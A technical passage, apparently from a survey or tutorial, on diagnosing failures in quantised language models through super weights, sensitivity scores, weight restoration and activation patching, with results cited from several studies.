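A super weight is the extreme case of a salient weight, and finding one takes a single prompt and no gradients. Yu and colleagues record the largest activation entering and leaving the MLP's output matrix ($W_{\text{down}}$ in the notation above) at every layer. In Llama-7B, both spike at layer 2, at input channel 7003 and output channel 3968. Each output is a sum of inputs times weights, so the two spikes together point to the weight connecting those channels. Yu and colleagues delete that weight and repeat the search until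 the large activations have mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had three super weights or fewer, and Phi-3-mini had six. The instruction-tuned models they checked had super weights at the same coordinates as the base models.

Deleting the one critical weight in Llama-7B halved the model's accuracy and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. It also made common function words and punctuation more likely. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are similarly critical in models that send each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts.

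Whether deleting a few weights breaks a model depends heavily on how those weights are found. In the replication by Subramanian and colleagues, only deleting weights at the published coordinates caused a collapse. Deleting two of them in OLMo-1B raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Deleting weights chosen by magnitude had no measurable effect in five models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, even though its top weights were larger (1.20) than OLMo-1B's (0.83). The five models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues didn't search them for activation spikes.

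The measured damage also depended on the metric. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Choosing the likeliest of four given answers is much easier than writing fluent text.

A super weight is a strong candidate when the failing copy was pruned, since pruning might have deleted it. It is a weaker candidate after simple round-to-nearest quantisation. The largest and smallest values in a block are themselves rounding levels. If the super weight is one of them, rounding stores it exactly and damages the other weights in the block instead, so restoring it changes nothing.

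### How well the scores predict the damage

*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the expansion against measured losses. Rounding Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.100. The gradient term was 0.0009 and the estimated curvature term was −0.00006, so the predicted rise was about 120 times too small. Rounding each of the 16 layers on its own also raised the loss, but the two terms together predicted a fall for eight of them.

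They conclude that rounding moves the weights out of the region around $w$ where the expansion holds. To test this, they moved the weights only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to their rounded values. The gradient and curvature terms came closer to the true change as $\lambda$ got smaller.

However, their numbers suggest a different main cause. If the expansion holds along this path, the true change minus the gradient term should be proportional to $\lambda^2$.

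| $\lambda$ | True change in loss | Gradient term | Remainder divided by $\lambda^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000181 | 0.0000089 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.000273 | 0.0000446 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.00100 | 0.0000892 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.000892 | 0.099 |

The last column is nearly constant, so the loss follows a parabola closely even for the full step. The real curvature term is about 0.091, some 1,500 times the size of Hu and colleagues' estimate and opposite in sign. With the right curvature, the expansion would have predicted a rise of 0.092 out of the actual 0.100, so most of the error came from the curvature estimate. They calculated it by multiplying gradients together, which can be badly wrong. If one averages the gradients over many tokens before multiplying, for example, they largely cancel. Larger steps may still break the expansion. *SignRoundV2* (2025), which deals with extremely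 low-bit models, makes that argument for cases where quantisation raises the loss a lot.

For choosing weights, the order of the scores matters more than their size. In the layer-by-layer results, the estimated curvature term ranked the 16 layers in an order only weakly related to the true one (rank correlation 0.2). The gradient term had a correlation of 0.7 with its sign kept, but taking its absolute value reduced this to 0.1.

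The ranking depends largely on where one measures the gradient. Suppose the loss depends on one weight's error $d$ as $L = d^2$, and the failing copy has $d = 1$. Restoring the weight lowers the loss by 1. At the original weights, where $d = 0$, the slope is 0, which predicts no benefit. At the failing copy the slope is 2, which predicts a benefit of 2. This is twice the actual reduction, but it is enough to flag the weight as damaged.

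Li and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. They restored one layer at a time to higher precision, left the rest quantised and measured the change in loss. Gradients from the quantised model ranked the layers correctly, though they overestimated the benefits. Gradients from the original model gave no meaningful ranking. Li and colleagues checked this only for whole layers, so the ranking of individual weights is less certain. Still, measuring the gradient at the failing copy suits a rescue test, because the test starts from that copy and restores a few weights. Some recent methods still rely on the original model. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) assumes the gradient there is approximately zero and leaves out interactions between layers.

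Hu and colleagues' solution is to average the gradient over the whole path between the two sets of weights:

$$L(\tilde w) - L(w) = \sum_i \delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(w + t\,\delta)\,dt$$

In the example above, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 1, which is exactly right. With 32 steps along the path, they predicted a rise of 0.1026 in Llama-3.2-1B, and the actual rise was 0.1024. They note that the method needs a finished quantised model before it can score anything. This is inconvenient for compression but not for a rescue test, where both models are available from the start.

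The equation is exact for any smooth loss, so the close match shows only that 32 steps are enough to calculate the integral. It doesn't test whether the individual scores are right. The path also moves all the weights together, while a rescue test restores a few and leaves the rest damaged. The score that Hu and colleagues use for ranking takes absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish a weight like B in the example from one like D.

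### Calibration text or the failing input

Each of these scores except magnitude also depends on the text used to compute it. Compression methods average over calibration text, but the weights that matter most on average may not be the ones responsible for a particular failure.

In the four-weight example, suppose C's input averages 0.5 in size on calibration text, while the other inputs average the same size as on the failing prompt. Multiplying each rounding error by the average input size gives C a score of 0.045, well below B and D, which each score 0.08. But on the failing prompt C's input is 3, and C is the only weight whose restoration brings the answer back.

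Averaging also removes most of the gradient. Training pushes the average gradient over many inputs towards zero, although *VisionMX* (2026), a study of vision models, notes that pretraining alone doesn't ensure it reaches zero. Even when the average is zero, the gradients on individual inputs can be large, because they cancel out. The gradient on a failing input therefore contains information specific to that failure, and a score that assumes a zero gradient loses that information.

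Super weights are the extreme case of this problem. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found nine weight positions that produced the largest activation spikes in every one. If one of these weights were badly damaged, the model would fail almost everywhere, so such damage can't explain why a copy gets one capital city wrong and the others right. To avoid picking such weights, an experimenter can also score the weights on similar inputs that the copy still gets right, then look for weights that score high only on the failures.

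Xiao and colleagues calculated their scores on examples of the task they wanted to preserve. They compressed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to about 2 bits per weight and tested it on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, of which the original model answered 66.5% correctly. Keeping the weights their score selected gave 49.2%. SpQR got 25.9%, about chance, even though it also used MMLU questions for calibration and kept slightly more bits. On the humanities questions, their lead over SliM-LLM, the strongest competing method, was 7.2 points when both methods used general text and 12.7 points when both used humanities questions. This suggests that their score benefits more than SliM-LLM from relevant examples. But the score is still averaged over a whole subject, which may contain many unrelated failures.

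Scoring weights by their gradient on the failing input favors any weight whose restoration would raise the right answer's probability, even if it has little to do with the failure. Among billions of small rounding errors, many will happen to push against the right answer, and undoing enough of them could correct a borderline case. When several failures seem to share a cause, it is safer to choose the weights using half of them and test the restoration on the other half. With only one failing input, it helps to compare the result with restoring the same number of weights chosen by the same score on a different failure.

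## Restoring weights: procedure and results

Once a score has identified a few suspect weights, it is easy to restore them and count how many correct answers return, but harder to interpret the count.

### The procedure

Let $w_{\text{fail}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ be the weights of the two models. The mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, one entry per weight, with a one for each weight to restore. The patched model then has the weights

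$$w(m) = w_{\text{fail}} + m \odot (w_{\text{ref}} - w_{\text{fail}})$$

A mask of zeros gives the failing model, and a mask of ones gives the reference model. The test has six steps:

1. Convert both models to the same number format. A 4-bit file usually packs two weights into each byte, so the experimenter has to unpack them before changing one.
2. Check the two extremes. Every input in the failing set should fail when the mask is all zeros and succeed when it is all ones.
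3. Rank the weights, or larger parts such as heads or layers, using some of the failing inputs. Set the mask to one for the top $k$.
4. Copy the masked weights and change nothing else.
5. Run the remaining failing inputs and the comparison set, with the same prompts and decoding as before. Record the share of failures that now succeed (the rescue rate) and the share of comparison inputs that now fail (the collateral damage).
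6. Repeat with different values of $k$, and with equally many weights chosen some other way, for example at random.

Step 4 is easy to violate by accident. Some compression tools, including common versions of GPTQ, choose the rounding in each layer after compressing the layers before it. If the experimenter makes a new compressed copy that exempts a few layers, the rounding may change in all the later ones. Some failures could then disappear because of the new rounding errors rather than the exempted layers. Copying weights into the existing failing model avoids this.

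The number of restored weights, or budget, matters because restoring every weight always works. The experimenter learns a lot about where the damage is if restoring ten weights is enough, but very little if it takes half the model.

### Restoring one part or damaging one part

The expansion used for ranking weights shows how restoring one part of the failing model differs from damaging the same part of the reference model. As before, $\delta_i$ is the error in weight $i$, $g_i$ is the gradient at the reference weights and $H_{ij}$ is the curvature. Damaging weight $i$ alone raises the loss by about

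$$d_i = g_i\delta_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii}\delta_i^2$$

Restoring it alone, while every other weight stays damaged, lowers the loss by about

$$r_i = d_i + \sum_{j\neq i} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

The extra sum describes how the error in weight $i$ interacts with the other errors. If they make each other worse, the sum is positive, and restoring the weight helps more than you would expect from the damage test. The sum is negative if they partly cancel, and restoring the weight can then do harm.

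*VLAQuantBench* (2026), a benchmark for compressed models that control robots, includes an extreme case of cancellation. With 126 layers quantised, a model scored 7.0% on one set of tasks. Quantising 41 more layers raised its score to 70.5%. Restoring those 41 layers in the copy with 167 quantised would therefore have cut the score by a factor of ten. The effect depended on how precisely the model stored its activations, and the experiments didn't establish what was compensating for what.

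Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, ran both kinds of test on nine language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They rounded each model to 4 bits, using one rounding scale per matrix row, and measured its average accuracy on 22 tasks with 200 questions each. They then raised one layer at a time to 8 bits. Models rounded entirely to 8 bits did about as well as the originals, so they used the 8-bit copy as the reference. The table gives the largest effect of any single layer, as a share of the accuracy lost at 4 bits. The layer that helped most when restored was not necessarily the one that did the most harm when damaged.

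| Model | Largest recovery from restoring one layer | Largest loss from damaging one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.9% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.9% | 13.4% |

The two tests give very different results for Qwen3-8B. Damaging any single layer causes at most 13% of the gap, which suggests that the harm is spread across many layers. But restoring the best layer recovers 40% of the gap, restoring the best two recovers 88%, and restoring the best three recovers all of it. The model seems to tolerate an error in any one layer but not the errors in all of them together. In the smallest models, by contrast, restoring one layer has less effect than damaging one. We would expect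 this if those models need nearly every layer to be accurate, although Hu and Ramachandran warn that the recoveries in small models are close to the noise.

### Lost facts in four compressed models

After diagnosing the failures, Zhou and colleagues moved on to repairing them in four models. Besides the 2,116 facts that Llama-3.1-8B lost at 4 bits, they collected 497 that Qwen3-8B lost, 507 that Mistral-7B lost and 774 that Gemma-2-9B lost. Llama lost 27% of the facts that the intact model knew, and the other three lost about 12% each.

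They first checked how far the right answer had fallen in the ranking in the failing runs. It had usually slipped only a few places and was still among the top five candidates. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the failing runs, the right answer still emerged in the middle and late layers, but more weakly than in the intact model.

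Their patching experiment supports this account, since the later layers of the 4-bit copy could still use a clean signal. A second experiment also supports it. Zhou and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at one position and layer at a time, and the 4-bit copy depended on the same token and layers as the intact model, even for facts it got wrong. They concluded that the 4-bit copy still did the same computation, but with less precision.

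To find where the precision was lost, they quantised the intact model in stages, first layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on. In Llama and Mistral, accuracy on the failing set fell sharply within the first few layers. In Qwen3 and Gemma, it fell steadily across all the layers. Quantising each layer on its own showed the same difference between the two pairs of models.

They also quantised one type of matrix at a time across all layers. In Llama, quantising only the query and key matrices, which determine the positions attention reads from, broke about 10% of the facts in the failing set. Quantising only the value matrices, which determine what information attention carries, broke 46%. The attention output matrices broke 11%, the MLP's gate and up matrices 29%, and its down matrices 50%. These shares add up to 147%, so for each fact, an average of about one and a half matrix types were each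 enough to break it alone. This is the same kind of overlap as between attention and the MLPs.

Zhou and colleagues based the repair on the layer results. They kept Mistral's first two layers at 8 bits, as they had Llama's. Qwen3 and Gemma had no obvious weak layer, so they gave extra precision to groups of weights with high kurtosis, which brought the average to 4.1 bits. Kurtosis is high when a few values in a group lie much further out than the rest, which makes the group hard to round well. A second stage, amplification, changed the model's output without restoring anything.

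| Model | What they protected | Rescued by protection | Rescued after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First two layers | 67.91% | 75.19% |
| Mistral-7B | First two layers | 66.86% | 81.26% |
| Qwen3-8B | High-kurtosis weights | 40.24% | 79.88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | High-kurtosis weights | 33.85% | 64.08% |

Only the first column of percentages measures weight restoration. Qwen3 and Gemma got only 0.1 extra bits per weight, while the other two models got 0.25, so the lower figures for Qwen3 and Gemma don't show that their failures are harder to repair.

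For the amplification, Zhou and colleagues found the layer whose logit-lens prediction was most confident and multiplied its logits by a factor between 2 and 9, depending on the model. Multiplying logits by a positive constant doesn't change their order, so amplification presumably helped by giving this layer more influence relative to the later ones. It accounted for about half of the final rescues in Qwen3 and Gemma. These rescues don't show which weights caused the failures, because amplification used no values from the intact model.

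Amplification might also have improved the intact model. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), researchers steered 30 attention heads in models with 4-bit activations, which raised Qwen3-4B's score on a retrieval task from 0.420 to 0.541. But the same steering also raised the full-precision model's score, to 0.609, so most of the gap between them remained. The researchers concluded that steering improved retrieval in general and didn't repair the quantisation damage. Zhou and colleagues can't use their failing sets to rule this out for their own method, because the intact model already gets every item in them right.

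### How much of the rescue was specific

Zhou and colleagues did not report a random-protection control, which for Llama would have meant keeping two other layers at 8 bits and counting the rescues again. Another of their experiments is a rough substitute. They compressed the same model to 4 bits with AWQ, which rounds the weights differently, and kept no layers at higher precision. This copy got 28.17% of the failing set right, and even a 3-bit copy got 18.01%.

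So at least 18% of these facts can survive coarser rounding if the errors are different. Many of them were probably borderline, like the image decisions in Rane's experiments that were restored when only the calibration sample changed. If 28% is a fair baseline, about 40 points of Llama's 68% are specific to protecting the early layers, which is still a large effect. A similar baseline for Gemma would leave only about 6 points, but Zhou and colleagues give no AWQ result for that model. AWQ is also an imperfect control, because its errors may be smaller as well as different.

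They also did not report how the repair affected the 5,661 facts that the 4-bit copy of Llama already got right. If the repair broke 5% of them, it would add 283 errors and reduce the net gain from about 1,437 facts to 1,154.

### Failures at 2 bits

Neither protecting the sensitive weights nor applying EoRA, a method that adds small correction matrices to a compressed model, restored the 2-bit copies. Zhou and colleagues call the problem at 2 bits "computation collapse", to distinguish it from the "signal degradation" at 4 bits.

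The staged experiment shows why a small restoration was unlikely to work. Zhou and colleagues quantised Llama's early layers to 2 bits, left the other layers at 16 bits, and tested it on the 5,661 facts it could still recall at 4 bits.

| Layers at 2 bits | Accuracy on the 5,661 facts |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First layer | 65.47% |
| First two | 41.65% |
| First three | 24.66% |
| First four | 10.72% |
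| First six | 2.51% |

Damaging six of the 32 layers was enough to lose nearly all of the model's performance. The reverse experiment, with 8 or 4 bits in the first layers and 2 in the later ones, also failed. The model's internal state stayed close to the original's (cosine similarity above 0.9) until it reached the 2-bit layers, where it diverged at once. A restoration would therefore have to cover most of the model, so its success would not show which part was responsible.

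Zhou and colleagues argue that the two kinds of failure differ in nature, not just in severity. On the failing facts, the 4-bit copy's MLP outputs still pointed in roughly the same direction as the original's (cosine similarity about 0.8), while the 2-bit copy's had almost no similarity to the original's. The researchers note that the boundary between the two kinds depends on the damage rather than on a fixed number of bits, so a better 2-bit method might produce repairable failures.

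### Choosing layers by patching or by weight statistics

Testing every layer is slow, so Hu and Ramachandran also tested whether three kinds of faster measurements could predict which layers were worth restoring.

The first method was activation patching, used to find the layers that the model's predictions depend on most. It identified the MLPs in the first and last layers. Raising those two layers to 8 bits recovered 55.5% of the lost accuracy in Mistral-7B, 21.6% in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3% in OpenLLaMA-3B. In the other six models it recovered 13% or less, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B it made accuracy slightly worse. The contrast between selected and unselected layers was largest in Llama-3-8B, where the two selected layers together recovered 2.2% and layer 1 alone recovered 43.7%.

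The second was the spread of each layer's weights, which identified the best layer in all three Llama models but not in Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-1.7B. In Mistral and Qwen3-8B, restoring the layers chosen this way recovered nothing. Choosing the layers with the largest rounding errors would also have failed, because the three layers that repaired Qwen3-8B were among those with the smallest errors. Restoring them removed only about 7% of the model's total error.

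These failures make sense because patching finds layers that matter to the answer even if rounding barely harmed them, and rounding error doesn't reflect whether a change affects the answer. Gradient and curvature scores combine both kinds of information, but Hu and Ramachandran didn't test them. Li and colleagues ranked layers correctly with gradients, so the negative result shouldn't be extended to every method that takes little compute.

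The third measurement was how far each task's pattern of attention-head activity shifted after compression. This shift initially seemed to predict which tasks would lose accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38, but the correlation fell to 0.05 after controlling for model and task type.

Hu and Ramachandran's results agree with those of Zhou and colleagues on Llama, where both point to the first two layers. They differ on Mistral, where Zhou and colleagues found the early layers most fragile but Hu and Ramachandran got the largest recovery from the last. They also differ on Qwen3-8B, where the damage looked uniform in one study and was the most concentrated of all nine models in the other.

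Several differences could explain this. Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ with a separate rounding scale for every 128 weights, which does much less harm than one scale per row. They also tested only factual recall. For Qwen3-8B, the direction of the test may also matter. Zhou and colleagues looked for weak layers by damaging the intact model, and Hu and Ramachandran also found no layer with a large effect when they tested in that direction.

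### Spending the same bits elsewhere

In most models, restoring a few layers was not enough. Hu and Ramachandran ranked the layers by how much accuracy each one recovered alone, then restored them in that order. On average, recovering half of the lost accuracy took 20% of the layers, recovering three quarters took 49%, and recovering 90% took 73%. Even these figures are optimistic, because Hu and Ramachandran used the same questions to rank the layers and to score the result.

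They also compared two ways to use 0.146 extra bits per weight. The first restored the best layers to 8 bits, and this budget was enough for about one layer. The second used a separate rounding scale for every 128 weights throughout the model. The second recovered more of the loss in all eight models where they could apply it, by 21 to 52 percentage points. In Llama-3-8B, for example, it recovered 78.8% of the loss, compared with 44.7% for restoring the best layers.

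If a small improvement across the whole model brings an answer back, a rescue from one layer is weaker evidence that the layer caused the failure. The finer scales don't help with diagnosis because they change every layer at once.

The study's results make it unlikely that a few layers explain most of the damage in these models. But the study measured average accuracy and had no failing set, so a few weights could still explain a particular failure.

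### Finding where fine-tuning stored a behaviour

*Weight Patching* applies the same copying operation to a different kind of pair. The failing model is a base model that doesn't follow an instruction, and the reference is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Both models get the same prompt, so if copying some of the reference's weights into the base model makes it behave like the reference, those weights contain at least part of what training added.

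The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and six instructions that a program can check, such as writing in all capitals or using no commas. The researchers copied one attention head or one MLP neuron at a time. A neuron here is one entry of the vector inside the MLP, and copying it means copying a column of $W_{\text{gate}}$, a column of $W_{\text{up}}$ and a row of $W_{\text{down}}$ (in their notation). For a head, they copied only the query and output weights, because several heads share the same keys and values in recent Llama models.

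Scoring the text after each copy would have been slow and noisy, so they used an internal score. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and took the average difference in the residual stream at one layer. Adding this direction to the base model made it follow the instruction much more often, which suggested that the direction was a usable signal. The score $F$ is the similarity between a model's state and this direction, and the effect of a component $c$ is the recovery fraction

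$$E(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_x\;\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ copied},\,x) - F(\text{base},\,x)}{F(\text{tuned},\,x) - F(\text{base},\,x)}$$

Even testing neurons individually took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-weight model and 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient estimate, measured at the base model, took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. The estimate and the exact test shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one. The researchers therefore use the estimate to find candidates and the exact copy to test cause.

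The most informative comparison is between components chosen by copying weights (weight patching) and components chosen by copying activations (activation patching). On the capital-letters task, activation patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers. Removing a few of them from the tuned model badly damaged its performance, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of the behaviour. Weight patching picked out neurons in earlier layers. Removing these also did serious damage, and copying their weights into the base model restored much more of the behaviour. The neurons probably help create a signal representing the instruction, which the heads pass on, so copying the heads without the neurons leaves them with no signal to pass on.

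The researchers included a randomly chosen set of components for comparison. They also checked whether the neurons were specific to their task by copying the top 2,000 neurons for one instruction into the base model and testing it on all six instructions. The improvement was usually largest for the instruction used to choose the neurons, so the copied weights did more than improve the base model's general instruction-following.

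The method has limits. The six instructions were the ones for which the researchers could find a reliable direction, and others might work differently. The early neurons also seemed to act as a group. Removing a fairly small set of them caused a sudden collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour, so testing neurons one at a time can underestimate each one's importance. Fine-tuning changes weights in directions that serve a purpose, while quantisation adds small errors to all of them, so a method that works on fine-tuned models may not find the cause of a compression failure.

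### A repair that did not restore the deleted weight

An informal experiment on OLMo-1B shows that a successful repair can look quite different from the original cause of the failure. The experimenter set one super weight to zero, which raised the model's perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model completed a sentence about Tokyo's location by placing the city in the ocean.

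The experimenter then froze the model and added a trainable list of numbers to the matrix row that had contained the deleted weight. Training these numbers for 400 steps to make the damaged model's predictions match the original's lowered perplexity to 25.2. This recovered about 93% of the lost performance measured by the logarithm of perplexity, or 99.7% measured by perplexity itself. The training text came from the same collection as the test text, so the repair may be less complete on other material.

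The exact cause of this failure was known, and changing one number would have undone it, but training produced a patch that changed many entries of the row. Keeping only the 16 largest changes made the patch much worse. The patch also bore little resemblance to the original row (cosine similarity 0.13), although this comparison is less informative because the rest of the original row was still in place.

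Each row of the MLP's output matrix determines one entry of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The patch could therefore change only the entry that the super weight normally feeds. It probably rebuilt the large activation there by combining other inputs.

Someone who saw only the repaired model might have concluded that the damage was spread across the whole row. A rescue test is less prone to this mistake because it copies values from the reference model instead of searching for new ones. Each weight it restores differed between the two models, but that difference may have contributed little to the failure, especially if the input was borderline.

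## Restoring activations, and why the answer can differ from restoring weights

Restoring all of a layer's weights doesn't guarantee the right output, because the layer still gets its input from damaged earlier layers. Activation patching avoids this problem by copying in the right output directly. The two methods can therefore point to different parts of the model, and comparing them helps show where an error comes from.

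### Error made in a layer and error carried in

Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx$ in the intact model. In the failing copy, its weights are $W + \Delta W$ and its input is $x + \Delta x$. The output is then wrong by

$$\tilde y - y = \underbrace{\Delta W\,x}_{\text{made here}} + \underbrace{W\,\Delta x}_{\text{carried in}} + \underbrace{\Delta W\,\Delta x}_{\text{product}}$$

The first term is the error from running the changed weights on a clean input, and the second is the error from running the original weights on a noisy input. The product term appears only when both the weights and the input are wrong, and it is small if both errors are small.

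Suppose a layer has a single weight, which compression changes from 2 to 2.1, and damage in earlier layers changes the layer's input from 3 to 4. The output should be 6 but is 8.4. Of this error of 2.4, 0.3 comes from the change in the weight alone (0.1 × 3), 2 comes from the change in the input alone (2 × 1), and 0.1 comes from the product of the two changes (0.1 × 1).

| What the experimenter restores | Output | Remaining error |
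|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 × 4 = 8.4 | 2.4 |
| The weight | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2.0 |
| The input | 2.1 × 3 = 6.3 | 0.3 |
| The output | 6 | 0 |

Restoring the weight removes the error made in the layer and the small product term, but leaves the error carried in from earlier layers. It closes only 17% of the gap, while patching the input closes 88%. Patching the output always removes the whole error, so it can't show which kind of error was responsible.

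The errors can also cancel. If the damaged input were 2.8 instead of 4, the output would be 5.88, which is nearly right. Restoring the weight would change the output to 5.6 and more than triple the error.

The same split works for a whole MLP or attention block. The experimenter runs the damaged block on the clean input, then the intact block on the noisy input, and treats the remaining error as the interaction between the two. When compression changes only the weights, the error in the block's input comes from the changed weights in earlier layers.

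### Why compression harms some texts more than others

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3-70B. They compressed the weights to 3 or 4 bits with several methods and left the activations at 16 bits. For each of 10,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens, they measured how much compression raised the average negative log-probability of the next token, and called this increase the text's quantisation error.

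Different methods tended to do badly on the same texts. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors had an average correlation of 0.82, although the average for Qwen was only 0.66. On average, two methods shared about two thirds of their worst 10% of texts, compared with 10% by chance. These methods round weights in quite different ways, so the exact rounding errors can't be the main reason why some texts are affected more than others. There was a similar overlap on the facts that Zhou and colleagues studied, where the AWQ copy of Llama also failed on 72% of the facts that the GPTQ copy got wrong.

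Chang and colleagues found that they could predict a text's error fairly well from the intact model alone. Texts with shorter residual-stream vectors in the last layer had larger errors. For 3-bit copies, the average correlation between vector length and error ranged from −0.66 in Qwen to −0.80 in Llama-3-70B. This is surprising because larger activations amplify weight errors more.

Their explanation is that normalisation reverses the order. Before each MLP, these models apply a step called RMSNorm to the residual vector $z$, which has $d$ entries:

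$$\text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\text{RMS}(z)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i z_i^2}$$

This divides the vector by the typical size of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight $\gamma_i$. A few outlier entries account for most of the vector's length, and the learned weights for the largest of them are very small. At layer 40 of Llama-3-70B, for example, the median weight was 0.155, while the weight for the largest outlier was 0.02.

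Suppose two texts have the residual vectors (10, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1), with lengths of 10.1 and 2.6, and $\gamma$ is (0.1, 1, 1, 1). After RMSNorm, the vectors are about (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76), with lengths of 0.4 and 1.3. The second text's vector is now the longer one, so the MLP multiplies its weight errors by larger inputs on that text.

The texts with large errors did have fewer outliers and, in the upper layers, longer vectors after normalisation. The length of the MLP's input also correlated with the error in its output, at above 0.6 in most upper layers. But this evidence is only correlational, because Chang and colleagues didn't change a vector's length to see whether the error changed. Their measure of output error also combines error made in the MLP with error already present in its input, so the correlation doesn't show that longer inputs amplified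 the weight errors specifically.

The affected texts were otherwise ordinary. They covered all 24 topics of a standard classifier, and texts that Llama-3-70B already predicted poorly had small errors. On a set of factual questions, the 3-bit copies of Mistral lost the most accuracy on subjects of medium popularity.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* appears to report the opposite. After their activations were rounded to 4 bits, four models each lost 43–51% of the facts that only that model knew. Three of the models lost only 6–9% of the facts that all four knew. Part of the difference may come from how the studies counted losses. That paper counted only questions that the intact model got right, while Chang and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy over all questions, which can only be small for obscure facts if the model knew few of them to begin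 with.

### Patching activations recovered more than restoring weights

For the restoration experiments, Chang and colleagues used the 1,000 texts with the largest errors under 3-bit AWQ. Compression raised Mistral's perplexity on these texts from 5.60 to 8.67. The researchers used the logit lens to track the model's predictions across layers. The compressed copy stayed close to the original until layer 33, and the original depended heavily on its last few layers to predict these texts.

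This made the weights in the late layers the most likely cause. But when Chang and colleagues restored every weight in the last seven of the 40 layers to 16 bits, perplexity fell only to 8.05, a recovery fraction of 20%.

They then left the compressed weights unchanged and patched activations from the intact model into the upper half of the layers. They tried the whole MLP output, the attention output, and the two vectors inside the MLP that the model multiplies together: the gate output, $\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)$, and the "up" output, $W_{\text{up}}x$. The table shows recovery fractions calculated from their perplexities for 3-bit AWQ.

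| Model | Perplexity, intact → 3-bit | MLP output | Gate output | Up output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.42 → 12.26 | 89% | 73% | −13% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.62 → 10.68 | 93% | 84% | 14% | 28% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.60 → 8.67 | 85% | 83% | −124% | 35% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.66 → 5.25 | 97% | 89% | 78% | 20% |

Patching the gate outputs recovered nearly as much as patching the whole MLP output. In Llama-3-8B, it lowered perplexity from 10.68 to 6.42, closing 84% of the gap, or 79% in log perplexity. Patching the up outputs recovered 78% in Llama-3-70B. Chang and colleagues call it ineffective, which is true only of the three smaller models.

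In Mistral, patching the up outputs raised perplexity from 8.67 to 12.49. One possible reason is that the model multiplies the gate and up outputs, so correcting one can make the product worse while the other is still wrong. If the correct values are 2 and 3 and the damaged ones are 3 and 2, the product is 6 either way, but correcting only the second value makes it 9.

A mismatch in scale could also have this effect. AWQ rescales some of a model's activations, so a value from the intact model may be the wrong size for the compressed one. Chang and colleagues avoided this by applying the same scaling to the intact model, which doesn't change its output. Patching the up outputs also made things worse with NormalFloat, a compression method that doesn't rescale activations, so a scaling mistake is an unlikely explanation.

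Their most useful experiment, on Llama-3-8B compressed to 3 bits with NormalFloat, separated the error that arises in the gates from the error already present in their inputs.

| What they restored | Perplexity | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.02 | 0% |
| Gate weights | 10.45 | 11% |
| Gate inputs | 6.53 | 83% |
| Gate outputs | 6.43 | 85% |

Correcting the gates' inputs recovered almost as much as correcting their outputs, even though the gate weights were still at 3 bits. Nearly all of the harmful error in the gates therefore came from their inputs.

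Chang and colleagues conclude that noisy activations are the primary source of the large errors. This describes the error at the gates well, but it doesn't explain where the noise began. These methods compress only weights, so every activation error must start in the weights. The experiments provide evidence against the gate weights and the late layers as the source, but they didn't test the early layers. Both Zhou and colleagues and Hu and Ramachandran found large recoveries from restoring early layers in Llama models of this size.

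The recovery fractions are also high because the intact model did much of the computation needed to predict the text. Each clean activation in the upper half of the model contains the results of everything the intact model computed below it, and Llama-3-8B received such activations in 16 layers. This affects the gate and up patches equally, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it makes the comparison with restored weights less fair.

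### When compression leaves the weights unchanged

Some engineers also round activations, which speeds up the model's calculations. If they round only the activations, there are no weights to restore. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* studies models like this, in which the weights are intact but the input to each weight matrix is rounded to 4 bits. Before rounding, each input was rotated, which means it was multiplied by a matrix that mixes its entries and spreads out any outliers. The rotation was undone afterwards.

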